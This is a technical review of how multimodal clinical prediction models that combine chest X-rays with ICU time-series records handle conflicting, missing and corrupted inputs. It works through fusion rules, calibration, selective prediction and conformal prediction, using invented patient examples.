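# Uncertainty from conflicting, missing and corrupted inputs in clinical models that combine imaging with time-series records

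## What these models combine and how their uncertainty is measured

Multimodal clinical models are machine-learning systems that make predictions about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a coming deterioration or death in hospital, from more than one kind of data, or modality. The models in this report mostly combine a chest X-ray with a time-series record, which is the sequence of timed vital signs, laboratory results and treatments in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Fusion is the step that combines the modalities into one prediction. Most of the work concerns intensive care units (ICUs), where staff and monitors take measurements around the clock and chest X-rays are routine.

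Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, reviewed 17 studies and found that fused models generally outperformed single-modality ones, with accuracy gains of 1.2% to 27.7%. Two of those studies had 20 samples or fewer, and none concerned intensive care. But a fused model gives the clinician only one number, so a predicted risk of 12% looks the same whether both inputs were recent and clean or the X-ray was a day old and the blood-pressure sensor was faulty.

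### One patient and five sources of uncertainty

An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman, enters intensive care short of breath. Staff record her heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood results throughout the first 48 hours, and take one chest X-ray at hour 6. A model must then estimate her risk of dying in hospital.

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) attributes the extra uncertainty of multimodal models to differences between the modalities, their imperfect alignment in time and meaning, and disagreement between them. It adds missing and corrupted inputs when discussing which cases a model should hand to a clinician. All five sources of uncertainty can affect the same patient.

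Our patient's image is a grid of pixels, her record is a table of numbers that grows by the hour, and the two go wrong in different ways. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists low contrast and varying radiation dose as typical problems with X-rays, and missing values and inconsistent documentation as typical problems with records. The sampling rate also matters for time series. Frequent samples capture fine changes but can lead a model to fit noise, and sparse samples can miss short events. A model that reads one value every two hours may miss a ten-minute fall in our patient's oxygen saturation.

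An accurate image can be out of date for the time being predicted, a problem called temporal misalignment. Suppose an X-ray shows a patient's lungs at hour 6, and the prediction is for hour 48. If fluid collected in her lungs at hour 30, the X-ray does not show it. Findings on repeat X-rays often change. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) reports that, among patients with several X-rays, the label for each of five common findings varied between X-rays in 31–56% of patients, compared with 5–10% for three rare findings. These percentages cover all of a patient's X-rays, which may have been taken far apart, so they don't measure how likely a day-old image is to be out of date.

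The X-ray and the last blood test would be semantically misaligned even if they were taken in the same minute. The image shows the size of the patient's heart and the state of her lungs. The record shows her blood glucose and level of consciousness, and no region of the image corresponds to either. Hayat, Geras and Shamout (2022) point out in *MedFuse* that many fusion methods were developed for video and sound, where the modalities share information and structure, and that this is often not true of medical data.

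Disagreement, a narrower term, means that one modality alone supports a different prediction from the other, as when a clear X-ray suggests a low risk while falling blood pressure suggests a high one. Inputs about different aspects of an illness can still agree in this sense, since an enlarged heart and a failing circulation can both indicate danger. Disagreement can also occur when nothing is wrong with the inputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray with signs of pneumonia. In a patient with fever and a raised white blood cell count, the signs probably do mean pneumonia, but without those findings they may come from collapsed lung tissue, fluid or even cancer. If the patient has no fever and is comfortable, the conflict with the X-ray is therefore useful evidence. A model may be unable to distinguish this kind of conflict from one that arises only because the X-ray is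 old, which tells us nothing similar about the illness.

The last source of uncertainty is missing or corrupted inputs. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, treating missing inputs as a question of availability and corrupted inputs as a question of trust. If our patient never had an X-ray, the software finds no file, and the designer can decide beforehand whether to leave the image out of the calculation, insert a stand-in, or refuse to predict. Missing inputs are also common. According to *MoE-Health* (2025), only 37.4% of admissions in one large database had the record, X-ray and clinical notes all present.

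Suppose instead that the tube measuring her arterial pressure is partly blocked and transmits readings that are too low. No value is missing, and the readings are plausible. A systolic pressure of 85 could mean shock or a faulty line, and a rule for bad inputs can apply only after the reading has been identified as bad. The model's own confidence may not help because, as Palo and colleagues note, the part of a network that processes one modality can assign a low variance to a corrupted or misleading observation, which makes the estimate look precise.

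### Two linked databases

Nearly all the evidence on pairing X-rays with intensive-care records comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR datasets contain its records and X-rays, respectively.

*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients, with admissions from 2008 to 2022. The curators deliberately left the data uncleaned to reflect real practice, and they warn that it may contain implausible values. Training on MIMIC-IV therefore exposes any model to some corrupted inputs, though nobody has labelled them as corrupted. To protect privacy, the curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between events. Researchers can still calculate how many hours separate an X-ray from a blood test, so temporal misalignment in MIMIC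 studies is measurable, and it results largely from how the researchers chose to pair the data.

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 X-ray examinations. In *MIMIC-CXR Database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024) explain that they identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all chest X-rays of those people from the same years. As a result, the benchmark counts some patients as having no X-ray even though they had many. For example, a patient who went from planned surgery to intensive care in 2014 and had an X-ray there every morning, but never had one in the emergency department, has no images in the collection. The MIMIC-IV documentation warns that linking the two databases introduces this selection bias.

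Linking imaging to time-series records also shrinks the data considerably. After dropping stays under 48 hours and stays missing either modality, Lechuga López and colleagues had 6,215 pairs left for predicting death in hospital.

### Early, joint and late fusion

Huang and colleagues classify fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the modalities. Early fusion joins the raw inputs, or features already extracted from them, into one list of numbers and trains a single model on that list. This training does not change how the features are extracted. Joint fusion also combines features, but it uses the prediction error to train the networks that extract them, so those networks learn to produce features that predict well in combination. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and merges their predictions, for instance by averaging or voting.

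With late fusion, our patient has two separate risks, say 10% from the X-ray and 70% from the record, so the disagreement is visible before averaging turns them into 40%. Early and joint fusion produce no separate predictions unless the designer adds them. However, Hayat and colleagues mention that late fusion requires both models to predict the same outcome. An X-ray archive may have labels for fluid or fractures but none for death.

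### MedFuse as the reference design

Hayat, Geras and Shamout published MedFuse in 2022, and later work on uncertainty often modifies it or tries to outperform it. MedFuse handles our patient as follows.

A two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that carries a running summary from one time step to the next, processes the record. The record covers 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and consciousness scores, sampled every two hours. After conversion to numbers, each time step has 76 entries, and the LSTM condenses the whole sequence into 256 features.

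The X-ray goes to a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network with shortcuts that let information skip some layers, which makes a network this deep trainable. It produces 512 features, and a further layer maps these to 256 so that the image and record features have the same length. A second, single-layer LSTM then processes the two sets of features as a sequence, first the record and then the image. Its final summary passes through a simple classifier that returns a risk between 0 and 1. If the X-ray is missing, the sequence contains only the record, and the rest of the procedure runs unchanged without a stand-in image.

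Hayat and colleagues first trained each extractor alone, the image network on 325,188 X-rays with 14 radiology labels and the record network on the clinical task. They then discarded the two single-modality classifiers and trained the extractors and the fusion module together. This is joint fusion by the definitions above, and Hayat and colleagues also call it that. Lechuga López and colleagues (2026), however, call MedFuse an early-fusion design and describe a version that places the two feature lists side by side, without the second LSTM. Results under the name "MedFuse" may therefore come from somewhat different networks. Without the two single-modality classifiers, the finished model has no built-in sign of disagreement between the image and the record.

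The rest of this report uses two measures of performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises the share of flagged patients who die (precision) as the model flags a growing share of the deaths (recall). A random ranking scores roughly the share of all patients who die, so AUPRC depends strongly on how rare the outcome is. In MedFuse's mortality test set of patients with both modalities, 209 of 1,373 died, so a random ranking would score about 0.15.

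On those patients, MedFuse reached an AUROC of 0.865 and an AUPRC of 0.594, compared with 0.825 and 0.500 for the best LSTM using the record alone. When Hayat and colleagues gave MedFuse the same patients without their X-rays, it scored 0.833 and 0.514, about level with the record-only model, so the flexible input worked as intended. In the second task, recognising 25 diagnoses, the gains were uneven, which illustrates semantic misalignment. Adding the X-ray raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.854 for disorders of the heart's electrical conduction and from 0.627 to 0.752 for a group that includes collapsed lung, but it brought no gain for septicaemia or shock.

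Some of MedFuse's mortality gain may come from information that no doctor would have at hour 48. The model used the first 48 hours of the record but the last X-ray of the whole ICU stay, which could be from day nine. The paper lists a test without the later images as future work. A newer benchmark, *MMTA* (2026), avoids this problem by setting a cutoff, either the time of the X-ray or 48 hours after admission, and using only vital signs recorded before it.

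The patients with X-rays also differ from the rest. The same record-only LSTM scored 0.861 on all test patients and 0.825 on those with an X-ray, so the second group was harder to rank. That group also appears sicker, since respiratory failure affected 28% of the test patients with X-rays, compared with 16% of the full training set. X-rays are evidently not missing at random.

Hayat and colleagues assumed that the time-series record is always available and did not test what happens when it is missing. *Amplifying Prominent Representations in Multimodal Learning via Variational Dirichlet Process* (2025) includes such a test on a readmission task. MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.717 to 0.705 with 70% of the images missing, and to 0.550, close to chance, with 70% of the time series missing.

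### Putting a number on doubt

A predicted risk can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the data, which causes aleatoric uncertainty. A loose sensor or a blurred image limits what anyone could infer about our patient, and training the model on more patients would not make her X-ray any clearer. The second is the model's limited knowledge, which causes epistemic uncertainty. If she has a rare lung disease and the training data held three cases of it, more such cases would help. The first kind calls for a repeat measurement, and the second for more data or a clinician who knows the disease. In their survey, Lechuga López and colleagues complain that most research measures total uncertainty and few studies investigate where it comes from.

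The usual measure of that total is predictive entropy. For predicted probabilities $p_c$ over the possible outcomes $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

With two outcomes and natural logarithms, entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the risk of death is 50%. It is 0.33 at a risk of 10% and 0.06 at a risk of 1%. A risk of 90% gives the same entropy as a risk of 10%, because entropy depends only on how far the probabilities are from even.

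Entropy cannot distinguish doubt caused by ambiguous data from doubt caused by a lack of knowledge. If ten copies of a model, trained from different random starts, all give our patient a 50% risk, the data are probably ambiguous. If five say 5% and five say 95%, the copies have learned different things and knowledge is lacking. The average risk is 50% in both cases, so its entropy is 0.69 in both. For a single ordinary network with two outcomes, entropy is calculated from the predicted risk alone and adds no information to it. If a corrupted X-ray lowers that risk to 2%, the entropy will also be low, and the prediction will look reliable.

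Whether such numbers deserve belief is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all patients with a predicted risk near 20%, about one in five should die. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

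For a risk of death, acc is the share of patients in the bin who died and conf is their average predicted risk. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a predicted risk of 5%, and four of them die, which matches the prediction. The other 20 have a predicted risk of 60%, but eight die (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which looks excellent even though the model is badly off for the high-risk patients, who most need a good estimate.

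*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) therefore also computes expected calibration error (ECE) separately for patients with and without a condition, which reveals differences between the groups that the average hides. A high ECE in one group can show that a model gives low risks to patients who have the condition, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death and 20 of them die. The model is perfectly calibrated across the 100 patients, but among the 20 who died, the predicted risk was 20% and the death rate was 100%, a gap of 80 percentage points.

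### Leaving the doubtful cases to a clinician

In selective prediction, the model makes a prediction only when its entropy is at or below a threshold set by the designer, and otherwise refers the patient to a clinician. The retained share is the fraction of patients for whom the model makes a prediction. The ten invented patients below are listed in order of entropy, and a predicted risk above 50% counts as a prediction of death.

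| Patient | Predicted risk | Entropy | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.10 | survived | right |
| B | 3% | 0.13 | survived | right |
| C | 4% | 0.17 | died | wrong |
| D | 6% | 0.23 | survived | right |
| E | 8% | 0.28 | survived | right |
| F | 90% | 0.33 | died | right |
| G | 25% | 0.56 | survived | right |
| H | 70% | 0.61 | died | right |
| I | 42% | 0.68 | died | wrong |
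| J | 55% | 0.69 | survived | wrong |

Without referral, the model is right for seven of ten patients. A threshold of 0.65 refers I and J, both errors, leaving the model right for seven of the remaining eight, or 88%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 also refers G and H, whose predictions were correct, so accuracy falls to five of six, or 83%, and a clinician has two more patients to review for no benefit. Neither threshold refers patient C, the remaining error. Her X-ray could be the corrupted one, and a threshold on entropy would have to refer nearly everyone else before it referred her.

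Since the right threshold depends on how many cases a hospital's staff can review, researchers often report an average over all of them. Lechuga López and colleagues reject the most uncertain 0% to 99% of test patients, compute the AUROC of those who remain at each rate, and take the mean. In steps of one percentage point, with $D_r$ for the patients left after rejecting $r$%,

$$\text{selective AUROC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=0}^{99}\text{AUROC}(D_r),$$

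and selective AUPRC is the same average with AUPRC in its place. At the strictest rate only about a dozen of their 1,242 test patients remain, which makes that end of the average fragile.

On the ten patients above, the AUROC is 0.79 with no referrals, 0.80 after two and 0.75 after four, an average of 0.78. If the model systematically underestimated risk and every prediction were halved, the order of the patients would not change, so the AUROC with no referrals would still be 0.79. But F would now have a risk of 45% and H one of 35%, the highest entropies in the group, so the model would refer these two patients first. Both died, and they had the highest predicted risks. The AUROC of the remaining patients would drop to 0.58, then to 0.40 after four referrals, and the average would fall to 0.59.

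## Theory of how combination rules treat conflict, absence and doubt

The combined estimate should be less certain when the X-ray and the record conflict than when they agree. Several popular combination rules do not meet this requirement, and some respond to conflict with an estimate that is more certain than either modality's alone. Entropy thresholds and referral policies are applied after fusion, so they can act only on the doubt that the combination rule preserves.

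### Multiplying Gaussian estimates

A product of experts combines modalities by multiplying probability distributions. Each modality has its own network, the "expert", which outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over a hidden quantity $z$. One can think of $z$ as how ill the patient is, although in practice it is a learned feature with no name. The mean $\mu_m$ is the best estimate of $z$ from modality $m$, and the variance $\sigma_m^2$ measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The precision is $\tau_m = 1/\sigma_m^2$. Another Gaussian, the prior, is the model's distribution over $z$ before any input arrives.

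Palo and colleagues give each modality a reliability weight $r_m$ between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from that modality's mean and variance. They raise each expert to the power of its weight and multiply the results, leaving out any missing modality:

$$q(z)\propto p(z)\prod_{m} q_m(z)^{r_m}.$$

Taking logarithms shows what comes out. The logarithm of a Gaussian is $-\tfrac12\tau(z-\mu)^2$ plus a constant, so multiplication becomes addition and each power $r_m$ becomes a factor in front of $\tau_m$:

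$$\log q(z) = -\tfrac12\tau_0(z-\mu_0)^2-\tfrac12\sum_m r_m\tau_m(z-\mu_m)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This expression is quadratic in $z$, so the fused distribution is also Gaussian. Collecting the terms in $z^2$ gives its precision, and collecting the terms in $z$ gives its mean:

$$\tau_f=\tau_0+\sum_m r_m\tau_m,\qquad \mu_f=\frac{\tau_0\mu_0+\sum_m r_m\tau_m\mu_m}{\tau_f}.$$

Precisions add up, and the fused mean is an average that gives more weight to precise, trusted modalities. The model applies these formulas separately to each of its 32 hidden quantities.

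The two formulas make up Proposition 1 of the paper, which also covers correlated quantities, with precision matrices $\Lambda$ in place of single numbers. The other three propositions follow from it. Write $V=1/\tau_f$ for the fused variance. By Proposition 2,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_k}=-\tau_k V^2<0,$$

so trusting a modality less always leaves the fused estimate less certain. Proposition 3 concerns absence. If $S$ is a subset of the available modalities $O$, and the remaining weights stay the same, then $\Sigma_S\succeq\Sigma_O$, where $\Sigma$ is the fused covariance matrix. In words, losing a modality can never make the fused estimate more certain. Proposition 4 measures influence. If the mean of expert $k$ shifts by one unit while its weight and precision stay fixed, the fused mean shifts by

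$$\alpha_k=\frac{r_k\tau_k}{\tau_0+\sum_m r_m\tau_m}.$$

This number is always below 1 and shrinks to zero along with $r_k$, so a weight near zero has almost the same effect as a missing file. But in a trained network, a damaged X-ray changes the mean, the variance and the weight together. The four propositions don't imply that the weight will fall, and only stress tests can show whether it does.

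An invented example shows how the rule handles conflict. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the X-ray and the record each have variance 1 and weight 1. If both means are +2, the fused precision is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the fused variance is 1/3 and the fused mean is 4/3. If the record's mean is −2 instead, the fused mean moves to 0, but the variance is still 1/3. The formula for precision does not include the means, so the size of the gap between them does not affect the variance.

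Yet the gap is informative. If two estimates of the same quantity each had variance 1 and their errors were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a gap of 4 or more would arise by chance in about one patient in 200. Such a gap suggests that one of the variances is too small or that the modalities are measuring different things. This check uses only numbers available before fusion, but the multiplication discards the result.

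By Proposition 3, adding the X-ray in the example lowers the fused variance from 1/2 with the record alone to 1/3, whatever the X-ray shows. Even a mislabelled image would therefore make the estimate look more certain than it would with no image. Giving the X-ray a weight of 0.2 reduces the effect, but the variance still falls to 0.45.

An expert with a low weight can still have a large influence on the fused mean. Palo and colleagues limit each variance to between about 0.0025 and 55. An expert at the lower limit has a precision of about 403, so even with a weight of 0.1 it would have 95% of the influence if the prior and the other expert had variance 1. Since the formulas contain only the product $r_m\tau_m$, a weight of 0.5 with variance 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with variance 2. Training on outcomes cannot distinguish these two cases, which is why Palo and colleagues caution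 that the weight is not a calibrated measure of input quality.

Conflict may still affect the final prediction through the fused mean. The last network in this model converts the fused estimate into a risk using only the mean, not the variance. If that network were a simple logistic function, the agreeing experts would give a risk of 79% and an entropy of 0.51, while the conflicting experts would give a risk of 50% and the maximum entropy of 0.69. Predictive entropy would then reflect the conflict even though the latent variance did not.

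That outcome depends on two convenient assumptions in the example. First, the experts were equally precise, so their estimates cancelled. If the record's precision were 5, the fused mean would be −1.14 and the risk 24%, which looks like an ordinary, fairly low risk. Second, the logistic function placed 50% at the middle of the scale. A network trained on a rare outcome might place the average death rate there. Deaths made up 2.73% of observations in the 48-hour mortality data that Palo and colleagues used, and a risk of 2.73% has an entropy of only 0.13. If the middle of the scale were at that rate, a patient whose modalities contradicted each other would look like a typical survivor. Palo and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training, which raises predicted risks and makes this failure less likely.

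### Averaging distributions instead

A mixture of experts, in the probabilistic sense, adds the distributions where a product multiplies them. (The same name also covers networks that send each patient through a few specialised subnetworks, which is a different idea.) For two experts with equal shares, the variance of the mixture is

$$\tfrac12(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)+\tfrac14(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 .$$

Unlike the product's variance, the mixture's variance grows with the distance between the means. If both estimates have a variance of 1, the mixture has a variance of 1 when both means are +2, and 1 + 4 = 5 when the means are +2 and −2. In the second case, the mixture has a peak at each estimate and little probability near 0, where the product has its peak.

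Mixtures have the opposite weakness of not reducing uncertainty when experts agree. Two agreeing estimates with independent errors should give less uncertainty than one. If each has variance 1, their product, without a prior, has variance 1/2, but a mixture's variance stays at 1 however many experts agree.

Late fusion by averaging is a mixture of this kind. For the patient with a 10% risk from the X-ray and 70% from the record, the average is 40%. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them, with no prior preference for either outcome, gives 21%. If both modalities had given 70%, the average would be 70% and the product 84%. Averaging also lets a designer measure conflict directly. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.67, while the average entropy of the two separate predictions is 0.47. The difference of about 0.2 comes entirely from their disagreement and would be zero if they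 matched.

### Belief, evidence and Dempster's rule

Evidential fusion reserves part of each modality's opinion for "don't know". For $K$ possible outcomes, a network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each outcome, and simple formulas convert these amounts into belief masses $b_k$ and an uncertainty mass $u$:

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1),\qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

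The masses sum to 1. The model converts them to probabilities by dividing the uncertainty mass equally among the outcomes, so $p_k=b_k+u/K$. Suppose the record provides 8 units of evidence for death and none for survival. Then $S$ is 10, the belief in death is 0.8, the uncertainty mass is 0.2 and the probability of death is 90%. With no evidence, $u$ is 1 and each outcome has a probability of 50%.

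Trusted Multi-View Classification, which Han, Zhang, Fu and Zhou introduced in 2021, trains one such network per modality and merges the opinions with Dempster's rule, the standard combination rule of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. The rule multiplies every mass in one opinion by every mass in the other. It credits the compatible products, discards the contradictory ones and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If $C$ is the discarded total,

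$$b_k=\frac{b_k^1b_k^2+b_k^1u^2+b_k^2u^1}{1-C},\qquad u=\frac{u^1u^2}{1-C},$$

where the superscripts 1 and 2 label the modalities and are not powers.

Suppose the record gives a belief of 0.8 in death and the X-ray gives a belief of 0.8 in survival, each with an uncertainty mass of 0.2. The product of the two contradictory beliefs is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for normalisation. The fused belief in each outcome is 0.16/0.36 = 0.44, and the fused uncertainty mass is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. The uncertainty mass has therefore fallen to about half that of either input, even though the inputs contradict each other. Predictive entropy is at its maximum because the probability of death is 50%. A hospital would catch this case if it referred patients by entropy, but probably not if it used the uncertainty mass.

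Lotfi Zadeh described a more notorious failure of Dempster's rule in 1979. Suppose the X-ray network has belief 0.99 in pneumonia and 0.01 in a clot in the lung, while the record network has 0.99 in heart failure and 0.01 in a clot, and neither has any uncertainty mass. The clot is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and gives it a belief of 1. But this result requires an uncertainty mass of exactly zero, which a network with finite evidence never has. If each opinion moves just 0.01 from its favoured diagnosis to uncertainty, the fused beliefs become 0.49 for pneumonia, 0.49 for heart failure and 0.015 for the clot. The uncertainty mass, however, falls to 0.005, half of what each modality started with, even though the two networks still disagree. For clinical models, this loss of uncertainty seems a more important failure than the one Zadeh described.

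Dempster's rule handles absence more sensibly. A missing modality contributes no evidence, so combining it with another opinion leaves that opinion unchanged. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) builds on this property. In its tests on images of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken digits, the average uncertainty mass rose from 0.19 with both inputs to 0.24 with only the image and 0.37 with only the recording, while accuracy fell.

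The size of the uncertainty mass is harder to interpret than the direction in which it changes. On a task of recognising humour in talks, the same model had an average uncertainty mass of 0.065 with all inputs present, but it was right in only 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. A low mass reflects a large amount of evidence, but that evidence can still be poor. Moayedikia also cites a 2022 result by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that models with different amounts of this uncertainty can reach the same training loss, so training alone does not determine the right amount.

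### Discounting modalities that conflict

Other evidential rules omit Dempster's discarding step. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence from the modalities, and averaging fusion takes its mean. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2025) prove two weaknesses of averaging in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*. First, averaging two modalities at a time makes the result depend on their order. With evidence of 3, 5 and 10 for one outcome, averaging from first to last gives 7 and from last to first gives 5.25, while averaging all three at once gives 6 in any order. Second, the fused uncertainty mass is the harmonic mean of the individual masses, so two confident modalities always produce a confident result, even when they support different outcomes.

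Their remedy is to move belief into the uncertainty mass before averaging. It starts from a degree of conflict between two opinions, borrowed from subjective logic, the formal theory behind these masses:

$$DC=\Bigl(\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k^1-p_k^2|\Bigr)(1-u^1)(1-u^2).$$

The first factor is the distance between the predicted probabilities, and the others are large only when both modalities are confident. Each modality then receives a discount factor $\eta$, the product of its agreements with each of the other modalities. In the simplest version, agreement is $1-DC$. The discount replaces $b$ with $\eta b$ and $u$ with $1-\eta+\eta u$.

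For the record and X-ray above, the probabilities of death are 90% and 10%, so the degree of conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 and $\eta$ is 0.49. Each uncertainty mass, and therefore their average, rises from 0.20 to 0.61. The following table compares four rules on the same invented patient, using values calculated from the published formulas, not experimental results.

| Rule | Uncertainty mass when both support death | When they support opposite outcomes | When the X-ray has no evidence |
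|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Adding evidence | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Averaging evidence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Only discounting gives the patient with contradictory inputs a higher uncertainty than either input alone. Bezirganyan and colleagues offer no theorem about this step, but simple algebra shows that it changes the uncertainty mass by $(1-\eta)(1-u)$, which is never negative. The size of the increase depends on $\lambda$, a setting the designer chooses, which replaces agreement with $(1-DC^\lambda)^{1/\lambda}$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 lowers the fused uncertainty mass in the example from 0.61 to 0.24. A hospital would have to choose $\lambda$ using data where it already knew which conflicts mattered.

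Bezirganyan and colleagues tested the method on five image-recognition datasets covering digits, birds, objects, faces and scenes. The "modalities" were mostly different sets of features computed from the same picture. The team created conflicts by replacing one of a sample's modalities with the same modality from a sample of another class, then measured how well the uncertainty mass separated altered from unaltered samples. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance level.

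| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Faces (PIE) | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Scenes (Scene15) | 0.54 | 0.53 |

On the face data, Dempster's rule gave altered samples lower uncertainty than unaltered ones, which would mislead anyone using the uncertainty as a warning. Discounting reversed this, partly because it was paired with a new function for converting network outputs into evidence. With the function used in earlier methods, discounting scored 0.34 on the same data. Plain averaging still failed with the new function, so the improvement required both discounting and the new function.

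The results on birds and scenes were weak because conflict is defined as disagreement between confident opinions. Swapping an input created little conflict on scenes, where every modality was already unsure, or on birds, where one of the two was. An X-ray network that is rarely confident in its predictions of death would have the same problem. Discounting also did not correct the predictions. On the objects dataset, altering the inputs reduced accuracy from about 99% to about 61% under all the rules.

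The loss function penalizes conflict between modalities, which pushes their networks toward agreement. This makes sense when every modality is a view of the same digit, but it is a questionable fit for medicine. An X-ray and a record can disagree for good clinical reasons, as in the patient whose X-ray suggests pneumonia but who has no fever. A penalty of this kind might train the networks to suppress disagreement that a clinician would want to know about.

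*EnTrust* (Mahapatra, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead models conflict as a separate component. The model outlines tumours, lesions and heart structures in combinations of MRI, CT and PET scans. It divides the image features into those the scans share, those specific to each scan, and those on which the scans contradict each other, and it penalises correlations between the three parts to keep them distinct. A generator uses all three parts to draw several possible outlines for each scan, and regions where the outlines differ count as uncertain. On four benchmarks, the expected calibration error was 36–40% lower than that of the best competing method, for example 0.061 instead of 0.101 on brain tumours. Removing the conflict component made both the outlines and the calibration worse.

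EnTrust works only on images that are spatially aligned, so that a point in one scan corresponds to the same point in another. A blood-pressure curve has no such correspondence with an X-ray. Even for scans, the regions it marks as uncertain lie mostly along tumour edges, where a radiologist would expect doubt anyway. Mahapatra and colleagues call for studies with human readers to test whether the uncertainty maps are clinically useful.

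### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Unlike these variances and masses, conformal prediction can guarantee how often a prediction will be right, for almost any model. It returns a set of possible outcomes, or an interval if the outcome is a number. The guarantee is on coverage, the fraction of cases in which the set or interval contains the truth. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%.

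1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Take $n$ further patients with known outcomes, the calibration set. Give each a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 patients this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible outcome and keep those at or below the threshold.

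With a threshold of 0.65, a patient with a 12% risk of death has scores of 0.12 for survival and 0.88 for death, so the set contains only survival. At a 45% risk, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question is a formal abstention.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any position among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

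This coverage is an average over all patients, so it can hide much lower coverage in some groups. Suppose a quarter of patients have no X-ray. If coverage is 94% for patients with both inputs and 78% for those without the image, the total is 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 78% = 90%. The method meets its 90% guarantee, although its sets miss the true outcome almost four times as often for patients without an X-ray. Coverage can also differ between outcomes. If 15% of patients die, sets that cover every survivor but only a third of the deaths also reach 90%.

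Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, prove both halves of this for gaps in tables of data. Overall coverage survives if the software fills the gaps with estimated values, whatever the reason for the gaps, provided it treats all patients alike when it learns how to fill them. Coverage for a particular pattern of gaps may still be far from the target. The reason is that missing information widens the range of plausible outcomes, and it does so unequally. In a linear model with Gaussian inputs, the shortest valid interval has length

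$$2q\sqrt{\beta_{\text{mis}}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{mis}|\text{obs}}\,\beta_{\text{mis}}+\sigma^2},$$

where $q$ depends on the target coverage, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $\beta_{\text{mis}}$ holds the coefficients of the missing variables, and $\Sigma_{\text{mis}|\text{obs}}$ is the uncertainty about them that remains after looking at the others. If the noise variance is 1, a complete 90% interval is 3.3 units long. Losing one variable with a coefficient of 2 and a remaining variance of 1 stretches it to 7.4. Losing a variable that the others predict perfectly costs nothing. A single correction for all patients is therefore too small for some patterns and too large for others.

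### Calibrating by what is missing

The obvious repair is to set a separate threshold for each pattern of available inputs. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction, because the groups divide the data like the rectangles in a Mondrian painting. It guarantees the target coverage within each group, provided the rule for forming groups is fixed in advance and each group's calibration patients are exchangeable with its new patients.

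Ten table columns have 1,023 patterns with at least one value present, and most will have few calibration patients or none. Zaffran and colleagues solve this by deleting values from calibration patients to reproduce the new patient's gaps. If the new patient has no lactate result, they delete lactate from the calibration patients who have it, recalculate the scores and use them to set the threshold. One version uses only calibration patients who end up with exactly the same gaps as the new patient. The other keeps every calibration patient, including those with additional gaps, and tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

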